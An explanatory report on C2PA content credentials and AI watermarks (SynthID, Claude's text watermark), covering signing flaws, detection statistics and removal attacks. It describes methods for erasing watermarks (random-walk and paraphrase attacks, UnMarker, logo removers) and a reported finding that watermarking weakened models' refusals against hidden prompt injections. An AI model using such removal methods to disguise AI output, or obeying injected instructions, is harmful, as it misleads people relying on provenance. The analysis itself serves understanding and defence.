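Google's Pixel 10 Pro writes the GPS position into an exclusion range, which the hard binding's hash does not cover. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of the phone's photographs, and ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. An attacker could use this method to make a photograph of a flooded street appear to come from another town without invalidating its credential.

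The gap exists to protect privacy. A photographer may want to delete a location before publishing, and an exclusion range allows this without a new signature. The study proposes protecting the whole file and handling deletions with additional signatures, so that a reader could tell whether a location had been removed or invented.

Responsibility for this flaw is shared, because the specification permits the exclusion, Google chose to use it for location, and ProofMode displayed the unprotected data to people checking a protected file. Clearly labelling the map "not covered by the signature" would remove much of the danger without changing the standard. Version 2.3 further weakened file integrity in one respect by extending exclusion ranges to another of the standard's hashing methods.

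### The Arizona photographs

In January 2025, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, launched a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic to add Content Credentials to his office's official pictures, starting with photographs of the legislature's opening day. Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025) said valid credentials would assure voters that a picture's content was authentic.

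One of the pilot's pictures passed validation that month. A year later, the unchanged file failed in both Adobe's and the Content Authenticity Initiative's tools. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They compare this short period of validity with American rules that require officials to keep election records for 22 months and broadcasters to keep records of political advertisements for two years.

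A trusted time-stamp is supposed to prevent this, but cameras often work offline. Google therefore built a time-stamping authority into the Pixel 10. Lynch and Hanna describe a clock separate from the one the user can set, which the phone synchronises when online and keeps running offline until it loses power. This looks like a good remedy for expiry, though it means trusting the phone's own hardware for the time as well as the picture.

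A credential can also stop being trusted when trust lists change. The certificate authority DigiCert (2026) warns that files accepted by today's evaluation tools may not be trusted later if the signer was not on C2PA's official list. An organisation that signs its archive with a trial certificate may have to sign it again.

Readers can mistake an expired credential for a forged one. If an official photograph has a failed credential a year after publication, people who want to dismiss the photograph can use that as an excuse.

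### Certification without technical review

C2PA's product certification programme may not catch a validator that accepts revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 of the programme set no security requirements for validators and examined neither a product's source code nor its behaviour. They recommend independent security audits.

Their abstract goes further and says the programme has no defined requirements at all, which does not fit the products that sign. Lynch and Hanna describe a requirement for hardware-backed evidence at the higher assurance level. Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate, it checks that the request comes from a genuine phone running an approved version of Android and a registered app, and that the phone created the key inside its security chip. This is a serious check on who may sign, but it does not establish whether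 the app puts the location inside the signed part of the file. The Pixel reached the higher level with its location data exposed.

### Signing on a device its owner controls

When a camera or laptop signs content, the person holding the device may be the attacker. Young and colleagues, in Microsoft's report of January 2026, contrast this with an AI service that signs its output in a data centre. The data centre's administrators have good reason to keep the signing service trustworthy, and users who request pictures have no access to its machines. On an ordinary PC the owner is the administrator, and most operating systems let the administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest.

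A hardware security chip can stop anyone from copying a signing key out of a PC, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program on the same machine from using the key. The resulting signature proves that nobody has changed the file since signing, but the statements in the manifest may have been false from the start. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot deliver what they call high-confidence results, and they worry that weak device signatures will damage the reputation of stronger ones from the cloud.

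They describe two improvements that existing technology allows. The device can store its certificate and key in protected hardware, and it can assemble and sign the manifest inside a secure enclave, an area of the processor that other programs cannot interfere with. A certificate authority can then use attestation to verify that the expected software is running unmodified. Phones are well suited to this because Android and iOS already isolate apps from one another and can detect whether the owner has removed the system's restrictions. PCs would need much more work, and many applications would have to run partly inside enclaves.

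An enclave also has to verify the source of its input. The Nikon camera signed the wrong picture even though its key was secure, so stronger key storage would not have helped. Apple's plan to sign raw pixels in the sensor hardware would provide the protection needed from the sensor to the signature. C2PA's threat model had already included this danger in general terms, as an attacker could feed a camera false data between the lens and the processor.

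Young and colleagues note that many high-risk situations call for signing on the spot, often with poor internet access, so photographers can't always leave it to a data centre. They suggest that validation tools should show when a signature came from a device with low security. C2PA's certificates can carry that information, but at the time of their report there was no guidance on how to display it.

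### C2PA's response and the prospects for repair

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study. C2PA (2026) promised "stronger security" through changes to validation and tamper detection when it announced version 2.3 in February 2026. Individual members have been more open about the limits. In *Where are you from*, Paquin (2025), writing as a member of C2PA's technical working group, compared credentials to clothing labels that people can remove, omit or fake.

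Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. The clearest match in the specification is a new field that records which version a manifest follows. They had criticised the lack of such a field. However, the field is optional, and version 2.3 still lets validators skip the online revocation check. Version 2.4 appeared in April 2026, the same month as the study, and Golaszewski and colleagues say it addresses none of their concerns. C2PA had little time to respond to the full text, although the main findings had been public since the February talk.

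Ordinary software updates would fix some of the worst problems. Makers of validators could have their tools check revocation by default, explain why a credential has failed, and warn that a location is unprotected, without waiting for C2PA. Nikon's fault was also in its product, and new firmware could fix it.

The loose time-stamp, the optional revocation check and the broad exclusion ranges are flaws in the standard's design. C2PA can fix them without new cryptography, but a new version of the standard helps only the files that follow it. Cameras already sold will keep producing old manifests until their owners update them, and validators will have to accept those manifests for years or reject many authentic pictures. Better certification also requires money and access to companies' code, but no new technology.

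Revising the specification cannot secure a PC against its owner or reveal a camera flaw that its discoverer keeps secret. Horshack published the flaw he found in Nikon's camera. If he had used it secretly instead, Nikon would have had no reason to revoke anything, and even the strictest validator would have accepted the pug image.

### How long a signature can last

C2PA's threat model describes manifests as open to validation "indefinitely" but puts attacks by quantum computers out of scope, and these two positions are hard to reconcile. Certivu, a company that sells a post-quantum alternative, lists RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 as the usual signature methods for C2PA manifests. For any of these, a sufficiently large quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key, and the certificate in every signed photograph contains the public key.

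Quantum computers may eventually let someone read encrypted messages recorded today. They would not invalidate a signature check made today, but once they made forgery possible, an old signature would no longer be evidence. A forger could sign a new picture in the name of a 2026 camera, and could also date it to 2026 if the time-stamping authority had used the same kind of cryptography. The hashes in the hard binding would be much safer, because known quantum attacks on hash functions are far weaker.

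Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. The best-known standard, ML-DSA, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026 Anthropic released its AI model's results on lattice cryptography, including a faster quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) concluded that the attack does not break ML-DSA but will probably improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. In December the American standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

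These results bear on what should replace today's credentials, but do not affect the credentials themselves, which do not use lattices. Separate, unpublished discoveries may matter sooner. The Record reported in December that they concern cryptography now in use and had led American officials to urge a faster switch, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Until details are published, outsiders cannot tell whether they affect C2PA's signature methods.

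Researchers have begun work on replacements. *Authenticity guaranteed* (Döring, 2025) describes work at T-Labs on post-quantum signatures for video on consumer devices, and cites a German government target of 2030 for quantum-safe systems. Senetas' *How a Monash student is securing the future of digital truth* describes a project to build post-quantum signatures that allow redaction and test them in C2PA-based systems. Both methods it names, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, rely on structured lattices. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions and so would not be weakened by better attacks on lattices. Its smallest signatures are nearly 8,000 bytes, compared with about 2,400 for ML-DSA and 64 for a common form of ECDSA. The extra size hardly matters in a photograph of several megabytes, but it would be a burden for a short text or for live video with a signature on every segment.

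A camera maker cannot switch to a new signature algorithm on its own, because C2PA's rules require validators to reject any signature whose algorithm is on neither the allowed nor the deprecated list. C2PA has to list the new algorithm and validators have to support it first. Retiring old algorithms will be harder. Removing ECDSA from both lists would make every old photograph signed with it fail validation, but keeping it on the deprecated list after someone has broken it would let forgeries pass along with genuine photographs.

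The standard practice in digital archives is to add a new time-stamp under a stronger method before the old method fails. The new time-stamp proves that the old signature existed while forgery was still impractical. C2PA already allows later time-stamps, but under version 2.3 a validator that finds a good time-stamp in the original signature must skip them. C2PA would have to change that rule and also make validators require a new time-stamp on any old credential after a given date. In the meantime, a newspaper that may need to prove in 2040 that a photograph dates from 2026 can have an outside authority time-stamp the file's hash with a post-quantum signature, and keep that proof with the original.

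## How do invisible watermarks work, and what does detecting one prove?

A digital signature is either correct or not. A watermark gives less certain evidence, because it consists of many tiny changes to the content, none of which proves anything alone. A detector adds them up into a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be to count as a detection. What a detection proves depends on that threshold and on what the watermarking software was doing when it added the mark.

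### Hiding a message in a picture

Google's SynthID, the watermark in the fake life-support picture of Senator McConnell, uses two neural networks, programs that learn from examples. The encoder takes a finished picture and produces a copy with slightly different pixel values. The decoder scores any picture for the presence of the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

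Google trains the encoder and decoder together. If x is a picture, f(x) the marked copy and d a measure of how different two pictures look, training reduces the decoder's mistakes while keeping

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest visible difference that the designers will accept. Between the encoder and the decoder, the training software crops, compresses, rotates or otherwise alters the picture. If the encoder put its mark in fine details that compression destroys, the decoder would make more mistakes, so over time the encoder learns to use features that survive.

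The encoder can also hide a message, or payload, for the decoder to read back. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can fit 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. That is about 17 letters of plain text, enough for an identification number but not for an editing history. When several companies share the system, each can have its own payload so a detector can tell their pictures apart.

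Reading the whole payload is harder than finding the mark. If the decoder read each of the 136 bits correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 136 right only about a quarter of the time (0.99¹³⁶ ≈ 0.25). Designers can store the same information more than once to correct such errors, but this leaves less room for the message. Google's decoder tests for the mark separately, and reads the payload only when somebody needs it.

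A stronger mark would survive more editing and hold more bits, but people might see it. Google's developers compare original and marked pictures side by side and guess which is which. They aim for a mark that keeps their success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected by chance. Outside raters look for flaws in only one version of each picture, which is closer to how the public sees pictures. Logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs are especially hard to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked, so even a picture from a generator that uses watermarks may not have one.

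### Marking during generation

SynthID adds its mark after an image has been generated, while other methods add theirs during generation. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Such a model can start from noise that contains a secret pattern. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern in it.

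Some of these methods provably cause no loss of quality, because the patterned noise is as good a starting point as any other. But they can make a generator's pictures less varied, and running the process backwards can be slow. Each mark also belongs to a particular model, so a company with many models may need many detectors. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, since social networks and search engines may eventually check most of what people share. They chose to mark finished pictures partly because they needed fast detection and a single detector.

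A watermark encoder that works on finished pictures can mark a photograph as easily as an AI-made image. Unless the payload records more, finding the mark is evidence only that the picture went through the encoder. The phrase "made or edited" in Google's public tool is consistent with this limit.

Video is a series of pictures, so an encoder can mark many frames and a decoder can combine the evidence from all of them. The mark must survive video compression and not flicker. In audio, the encoder changes the sound wave too slightly for listeners to notice, and the decoder has to find the mark in a clip that may start at any point. With both audio and video, software can mark the early parts while the generator is still producing the later ones. A still image has to be complete before it can be marked, so marking it always adds some delay.

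### Setting the threshold

Some detectors use the payload itself to decide whether a mark is present. Suppose an operator hides the same secret string of 256 random bits in every picture its generator makes. The detector reads 256 bits from a picture and counts how many match the string. In an unmarked picture each bit should match by chance half of the time. The average number of matches is then 128, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is

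√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

About 95% of unmarked pictures should score between 112 and 144. If the operator sets the threshold at 192, an unmarked picture has to score eight standard deviations above the average to trigger a false alarm, which should happen less than once in a quadrillion pictures. The detector will still recognize a marked picture if cropping or compression has spoiled up to 64 of its bits.

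This calculation assumes that the bits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, but Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually do not. Some patterns in ordinary photographs may push several bits the same way. If, in an extreme case, the bits matched or failed to match in blocks of eight, the test would amount to 32 coin tosses, and about one unmarked picture in 290 would reach the threshold.

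Google therefore measures false alarms directly. It runs the decoder on a set of N pictures that it knows to be unmarked, and compares each new picture with them:

p = (1 + number of unmarked test pictures that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A low p means few unmarked pictures score as high as the new one. If the operator reports a mark only when p is at most 0.001, no more than one unmarked picture in a thousand should trigger a false alarm. The size of the test set limits how strong the evidence can be. With 999 test pictures, p can't fall below 0.001, so an operator who wants to promise one false alarm in a million needs about a million test pictures. The test pictures also have to resemble the ones people will later submit, since a set of holiday photographs would be a poor guide to false alarms on scanned documents.

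The operator can run a similar comparison with pictures it knows are marked, and set the detector to return no result for pictures that fit neither group well. This reduces both kinds of error but leaves some people without an answer.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A text watermark uses the choices a language model makes as it writes, because text has no pixels to adjust and changing a letter would misspell a word. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

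Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives two examples of how much the random draw of the next word can matter. After "the capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability falls on "Berlin", so the draw changes almost nothing. After a sentence about cold weather, "grey" and "overcast" may be about equally likely, and either would fit. A watermark uses a secret key to make choices of this second kind. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the text matches it more often than chance would explain.

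Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, traces the idea to a scheme that Scott Aaronson sketched in 2022 while he was at OpenAI. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simpler version. Their software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then raises the odds of the green tokens. The detector counts green tokens, which should make up about half of an unmarked text. The mark is easy to test for, but a strong one makes the writing worse because it directly changes the odds of words.

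SynthID-Text, Google's system for text, tries to leave those odds unchanged on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token:

1. The software hashes the secret key together with the previous four tokens. The result is a seed, a number that determines all the later scores.
2. From the seed it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a fresh set of scores for each of m rounds. The scores are pseudorandom, meaning that they look random to anyone without the key but the key always reproduces them.
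3. It draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely token will appear many times among them.
4. It puts the candidates in pairs. In each pair the one with the higher score for round one goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners meet in new pairs under the scores for round two, and so on until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of one half and the tournament has a single round, with two candidates. If both words have the same score, the result is a coin toss. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to three quarters. If the scores are reversed, it falls to one quarter. These cases balance out over many keys, so "grey" appears half the time, just as it would without a watermark. The watermark is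 the excess in the winning word's average score, which is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for words chosen without the key.

For two words with probabilities p and 1 − p, the winner's average score after one round is

½ + p(1 − p)/2

If one of the words has a probability of 99%, the average is only about 0.505, and if there is no choice at all, it is exactly 0.5. A model that is nearly certain of the next word therefore leaves almost no mark. The freedom to choose between words is called entropy. Larger models and models trained on human feedback tend to have less of it, so progress in AI may make text harder to mark.

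More rounds give more evidence per token, but each round leaves less entropy for the next. In the example with "grey" and "overcast", the average score falls from 0.625 in the first round to about 0.61 in the second. Dathathri and colleagues use 30 rounds in most of their experiments. Literally running a 30-round tournament would require over a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate each token's chance of winning instead.

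Tournaments between pairs of candidates provably leave the average probability of each token unchanged. To extend this guarantee to a whole response, the software skips the watermark whenever the same four preceding tokens have already served as a seed in that response. Without this rule, repeated phrases would keep getting the same scores, which can trap the text in a loop. Tournaments can also compare three or more candidates at a time. This makes the watermark stronger but changes the token probabilities, so Google uses pairs in its Gemini chatbot.

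### Testing a passage of text

To test a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the scores of every token in all m rounds. It does not need the language model. For a text of n tokens, the simplest test takes the mean of these mn scores and calculates

z = (mean score − ½) / √(1/(4mn))

If the text was written without the key, the mean should be about ½, and z is the number of standard deviations the observed mean lies above ½.

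With a 30-round tournament, a 50-token passage with a mean score of 0.52 has a z of about 1.55, and roughly 6% of unmarked passages would score as high by chance. With the same mean, a 200-token passage has a z of about 3.1, and only about 0.1% of unmarked passages would score as high. Quadrupling the length doubles z because the spread of mean scores shrinks with the square root of the length. At a false positive rate of 1% (z = 2.33), a mean of 0.52 becomes detectable at about 113 tokens. A factual passage with fewer free choices might have a mean of only 0.51 and would need about 450 tokens. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the EU's code on marking AI content exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens.

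The formula assumes that the scores are independent, a weakness it shares with the 256-bit test for pictures. Reference lists, tables and standard legal phrases repeat runs of words, which produce the same seeds and scores each time. A run that scores high by chance therefore counts several times. Blopig recommends scoring each repeated run only once and measuring false positives on the kind of text people will test, such as scientific papers.

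Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold by scoring human-written answers to questions from an online forum and choosing the score that 1% of the answers exceeded. In tests on three publicly available models, SynthID-Text detected more of the marked text at that threshold than a version of Aaronson's method did. Its advantage was largest when the models had little freedom in choosing words. A detector can also decline to judge uncertain passages, as the one for pictures can, but it will decline most often on short ones.

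### Claude's watermark

Google had watermarked Gemini's text for about two years when a major competitor, Anthropic, announced in August 2026 that it would use the same method. To comply with EU law, new versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude would watermark their text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text. The key and a few preceding words determine choices that would otherwise depend on a random number, and the software adds no hidden characters. The mark does not identify the user or the conversation.

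Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark is weak wherever Claude has few choices about wording. A short passage contains too few choices to test. In a factual passage, many words have only one correct option, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code must often be exact, so the watermark appears mainly in places such as comments, where the wording is free. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, nearly all the words are still that person's, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

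A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even if the writer did all the research and thinking in another language. Blopig points out that researchers who are not native English speakers depend more on translation, so a journal that treated the watermark as proof of ghostwriting would hurt them most. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a similar concern about press releases that people draft and then ask Claude to clean up, translate or format. According to Anthropic, the watermark would be easy to detect in the translated releases, but probably not in those that Claude only formatted.

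Anthropic concludes that a detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it may have come from another company's model, which would use a different key or no watermark, or rewriting may have removed the mark.

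A positive result may one day have a cause other than Claude's involvement in the text. If a company trains a new model on large amounts of Claude's writing, that model may become slightly more likely to use the words that Claude's watermark key favoured. Blopig suggests that the detector might then respond weakly to text that Claude never touched. Nobody yet knows whether the effect would be large enough to measure with realistic training data.

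In August Anthropic said it would soon offer a detector for text. The detector was still in private preview in early December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Eligible organisations, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, can request access. Some businesses can also use it to check their own output. Anyone can use the web tool described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but it reads Content Credentials in files and does not test text. In late November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text for Claude's mark.

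Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Outsiders can't calculate these rates from the formula either, because the company hasn't said how many rounds its tournament has. A fact-checker with access to the detector can test a suspicious article, but has no published figures on how often the results are wrong.

Restricting access to the detector helps protect the watermark, since people who can test unlimited texts can use the results to attack it. But it also leaves Anthropic in control of both the key and the evidence. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) distinguishes detection by a model's owner from detection by third parties, who lack access to the model's internals, and notes that watermarks make the owner's task easier. A student accused on the basis of Claude's watermark could not repeat the test without Anthropic's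 help. Independent researchers could at least measure the detector's error rates on texts of known origin and publish them without revealing the key.

### Does the watermark change the output?

Anthropic says that watermarking does not affect the quality of Claude's output, and that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. The most detailed public evidence comes from Google. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the range of chance.

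In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking also slowed generation only slightly. On one model, the time to produce a token rose from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

These tests support the claim that ordinary readers will not notice the watermark. They are less reassuring about AI agents, which use a model's output to run programs, send messages or change files. A single different word may change what an agent does, and an average over millions of chats could hide a rise in rare mistakes. Google's system also makes separate responses to the same question somewhat more alike, which could matter to a scientist who asks a model for many different candidate designs.

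In September 2026, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reported tests of six models with and without SynthID-Text, in the configuration that should preserve quality. The company found that the watermark changed how often models called the right software tools, and weakened their refusals when an attacker had hidden instructions in the material they were reading (a prompt injection). On some models, adding the watermark changed more individual results than changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

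Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers think that agents need more protection. Its results also don't measure Claude, because Anthropic has not published its watermark's settings. Some differences between two sets of runs are normal, since a model that chooses words at random will not behave identically twice. The comparison with temperature gives a rough idea of scale, but comparing pairs of unmarked runs would give a fairer baseline.

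Still, the findings are compatible with Google's proof, because the proof concerns the average over all possible keys, while a company uses one key for a long time. Lasso found that the effect depended on the model and the key, and that changes in opposite directions could cancel out in an overall score. For example, suppose that a model given a harmful request has a 90% chance of starting its reply with a word that leads to a refusal, and a 10% chance of starting with one that leads to compliance. After one round of the tournament, the chance of compliance is 19% if the key favours the compliant word, 1% if it favours the refusal, and 10% if the two words tie. The average over all keys is still 10%. With 30 rounds, a given key would almost completely determine the choice.

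In most of a response this hardly matters, because the preceding four words keep changing and so do the scores. It may matter more at the start of a reply. In the published method, the seed for the first token comes from the end of the prompt, and chat programs often end every prompt with the same few tokens. The first word of every reply could then get the same scores, which would bias the model toward the same words each time. Google's method can also skip seeds it used in recent responses, which would reduce the problem but leave more text unmarked.

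Anthropic's claim therefore seems well supported for prose that people read, but the public evidence does not cover agents. Anyone building an agent on a watermarked model should test its refusals and tool calls with the watermark on, and repeat the tests if the provider changes the key.

### Checking 10,000 essays

Rare marks cause the same problem for a watermark detector as rare AI-made pictures do for a classifier. In a hypothetical example, a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 5% carry a watermark. Its detector finds 88% of the marked essays and has a false positive rate of 1%.

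| | Detector reports a mark | Detector reports no mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked essays | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| Unmarked essays | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Of the 535 essays the detector flags, 95 (about 18%) have no watermark. The false positive rate is only 1%, but there are 19 times as many unmarked essays as marked ones. If only 1% of the essays were marked, the detector would flag 88 marked essays and 99 unmarked ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

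Blopig expects a keyed watermark to catch long passages copied straight from Claude with "essentially zero false accusations". That would require a much stricter threshold. If the university allowed only one false positive per thousand unmarked essays, it would wrongly report about 10 essays instead of 95. But it would find only about 66% of the marked essays (330) instead of 88%, assuming the scores of marked and unmarked essays follow bell curves of equal width. About 97% of its reports would then be correct.

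Even a correct detection would not prove misconduct. Some of the 440 students may have written their essays in another language and asked Claude to translate them, and others may have had permission to use it.

The university also cannot identify the false positives by running the detector again, because the same words and the same key always give the same score. It would need separate evidence, such as the student's drafts or a conversation about the essay.

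## Can watermarks be removed or copied onto other content?

The SynthID watermark in the fake picture of Senator McConnell on life support survived screenshots on several platforms. But a watermark that survives years of such accidental damage may still fail against a deliberate attack. Someone who wants to remove it can try one alteration after another until something works, and someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can try to copy a watermark onto it.

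### Ordinary damage

Google's developers drew up a list of 30 alterations that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app, including cropping, rotation, compression, filters and pasted text. They applied these to 10,000 photographs, marked in turn with SynthID-O (the version for Google's partners) and with seven models from other developers. They set every detector to a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues report how many of the marks each detector still found:

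| Alteration | SynthID-O | Seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 90–100% |
| Change of shape, such as cropping or rotation | 99.98% | 25–84% |
| Several alterations combined | 99.96% | 22–96% |
| All 30, at varying strength | 99.98% | 66–91% |
| All 30, at full strength | 99.72% | 54–83% |

The comparison somewhat favours Google, whose developers chose the alterations and could prepare their system for them. But the gap is wide and reflects a weakness in earlier work. Gowal and colleagues point out that other developers often left small rotations and simple flips out of their tests.

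When the developers combined alterations at full strength, SynthID-O's decoder still detected 98% of the watermarks but read only 89% of the payload bits correctly, or about 14 errors in a 136-bit message. The decoder may therefore detect a watermark in a badly damaged picture without being able to identify which company's software added it.

Editing weakens a text watermark too. In the published design of SynthID-Text, a token's scores depend on that token and the four before it, so they carry the watermark only if all five survive. If an editor changes one token in ten at random, about 59% of the tokens still carry it (0.9⁵), and the passage must be nearly three times as long to give equally strong evidence. Anthropic has published no such figures for Claude. It expects light editing to leave part of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it, though it adds that whether the rewritten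 text is still AI-generated is debatable.

AI picture editors may damage or remove a watermark even when the user doesn't intend it. Many of them add noise to a picture and let a diffusion model rebuild it with the requested change. A watermark is a faint pattern unrelated to the scene, so the model may not rebuild it. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benign editing, by people who only want a better picture, from opportunistic editing, by people who suspect that the edit will also weaken the mark, and from adversarial editing, which targets the detector. The result can look the same in all three cases, so a missing mark is poor evidence of intent. The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect such damage but doesn't measure it, and the figures in its tables are labelled "hypothetical but realistic".

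### The impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The paper calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without clearly spoiling the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as replacing a certain share of the words.

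Suppose a student gets an essay from a watermarked model and wants to remove the watermark. She only has to turn it into another essay that would earn the same grade. Many such essays exist, and a detector with a low false positive rate must classify nearly all of them as unmarked, or it would flag essays that people wrote honestly.

The first assumption is that she can tell whether a changed essay is as good as the original. The second is that she can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over time, could lead to any other good essay. If she keeps only the changes that do no harm, she wanders at random among good essays. Eventually her position has almost nothing to do with where she began or with the secret key. The probability that her essay now tests as unmarked is at least

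(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)

where ε₁ is the detector's false positive rate and ε₂ measures how much her position still depends on the starting point. If both are 1%, she succeeds about 98% of the time. That is the simplest case. The main theorem makes weaker assumptions about the essays and guarantees only about half that success rate, though a fuller version can come close to 1 − ε₁.

The student doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of which watermark the company uses, so the argument holds even if the company keeps its detector secret. Her own software can also be weaker than the model that wrote the essay.

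The theorem does not establish how many changes a real attack would take, and the number could be impractically large. It also guarantees only that the attacker's result will be of equal quality, not that it will keep the same meaning. That is enough for a student who can submit any essay of similar quality, but not for someone who has to keep a particular text or picture. Weak watermarks remain possible, and Zhang and colleagues consider them useful for keeping AI output out of training data and for catching people who make little effort to hide their use of AI.

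### Does the attack work in practice?

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of the attack on three text watermarks. The average z-scores started between 3.5 and 8.2 and fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the 1.645 threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to +1 and rated the attacked versions slightly worse, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09. The attack also pushed the average scores of two image watermarks below the same threshold, to −0.09 and −0.14.

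These figures make the attack look slightly better than it is. The quality scores for text include only cases where the attack succeeded, and some texts remain above the threshold even though the average is below it. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), a plain-language account of the attack, describes it as a proof of concept that is neither perfect nor very efficient.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, then tested the two assumptions directly in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025). To check whether an attacked text can still be traced to its original, they showed AI models the attacked text and two possible originals, and asked which one it came from. In 4,555 trials, the models always found the right answer eventually, although the weakest needed help from stronger ones in about 1% of cases. The team also compared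 automated judges of quality with human readers. The best judge scored about 77% on a measure that counts both bad changes it accepted and good ones it rejected.

With these tools, the attack removed the team's three text watermarks 26% of the time. The success rate fell to about 10% after people checked whether the text had kept its quality.

The test of origins is stricter than an attacker needs, since a text can lose its watermark and still resemble its source. The 10% figure is better evidence because it measures what an attacker wants. The theorem still holds whenever its assumptions do, but the figure shows that the tools of the time did not satisfy them. Edelman and colleagues had predicted that this would change as AI improved. A better model is a better judge of quality, which helps the attacker, but its output is no easier to watermark. AI models have improved greatly since the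 Los Angeles tests, so the success rate in those tests probably understates how well the attack would work today.

Paraphrasing the text, by hand or with a tool, is a simpler attack, and Young and colleagues state that every text watermark is vulnerable to it. Pang (2024) had already found in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* that common design choices left text watermarks "surprisingly susceptible" to removal.

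### Removing marks from pictures

Visible marks are the easiest to remove. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a small cloud logo on every video. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three of the websites that offered to erase it, and all three worked.

Hidden marks take more skill to remove, but researchers have been doing it for years, and in 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a competition in watermark removal. The best-known attack of 2025, UnMarker, relies on the idea that any mark that is both invisible and hard to destroy has to alter how brightness varies across the whole picture, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. An attacker can look for these traces without knowing the company's secret design, so secrecy gives little protection. The article's title goes too far, though, because a mark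 that a skilled attacker can erase may still identify content from the many people who never try to remove it.

Success rates vary widely between removal methods. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) compared six of them. One removed the mark from 2 of 186 pictures (1.1%) and another from 334 of 500 (66.8%). The study also found that removal leaves traces. A forensic detector trained on one method's output could tell that output from clean pictures, even when the watermark was gone. This could help investigators, but only with methods they already know. The traces also show how a picture was altered, not where it came from, so a real photograph put through the same software might be flagged too.

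*MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID withstood one attack but failed against stronger ones in a test on 20 pictures. The test shows that the watermark can fail, but the sample is too small to give more than a rough idea of how often.

Gowal and colleagues at Google call perfect security impossible, and aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out on a large scale. Their aim does not extend to attackers who have a copy of the detector. Their results for SynthID-O cover ordinary alterations but include no success rates for deliberate attacks, so people outside Google cannot judge how expensive an attack would be. Google can improve its decoder at any time, but it can't strengthen the watermarks in images that people have already downloaded, so those images keep any weakness left by an older encoder.

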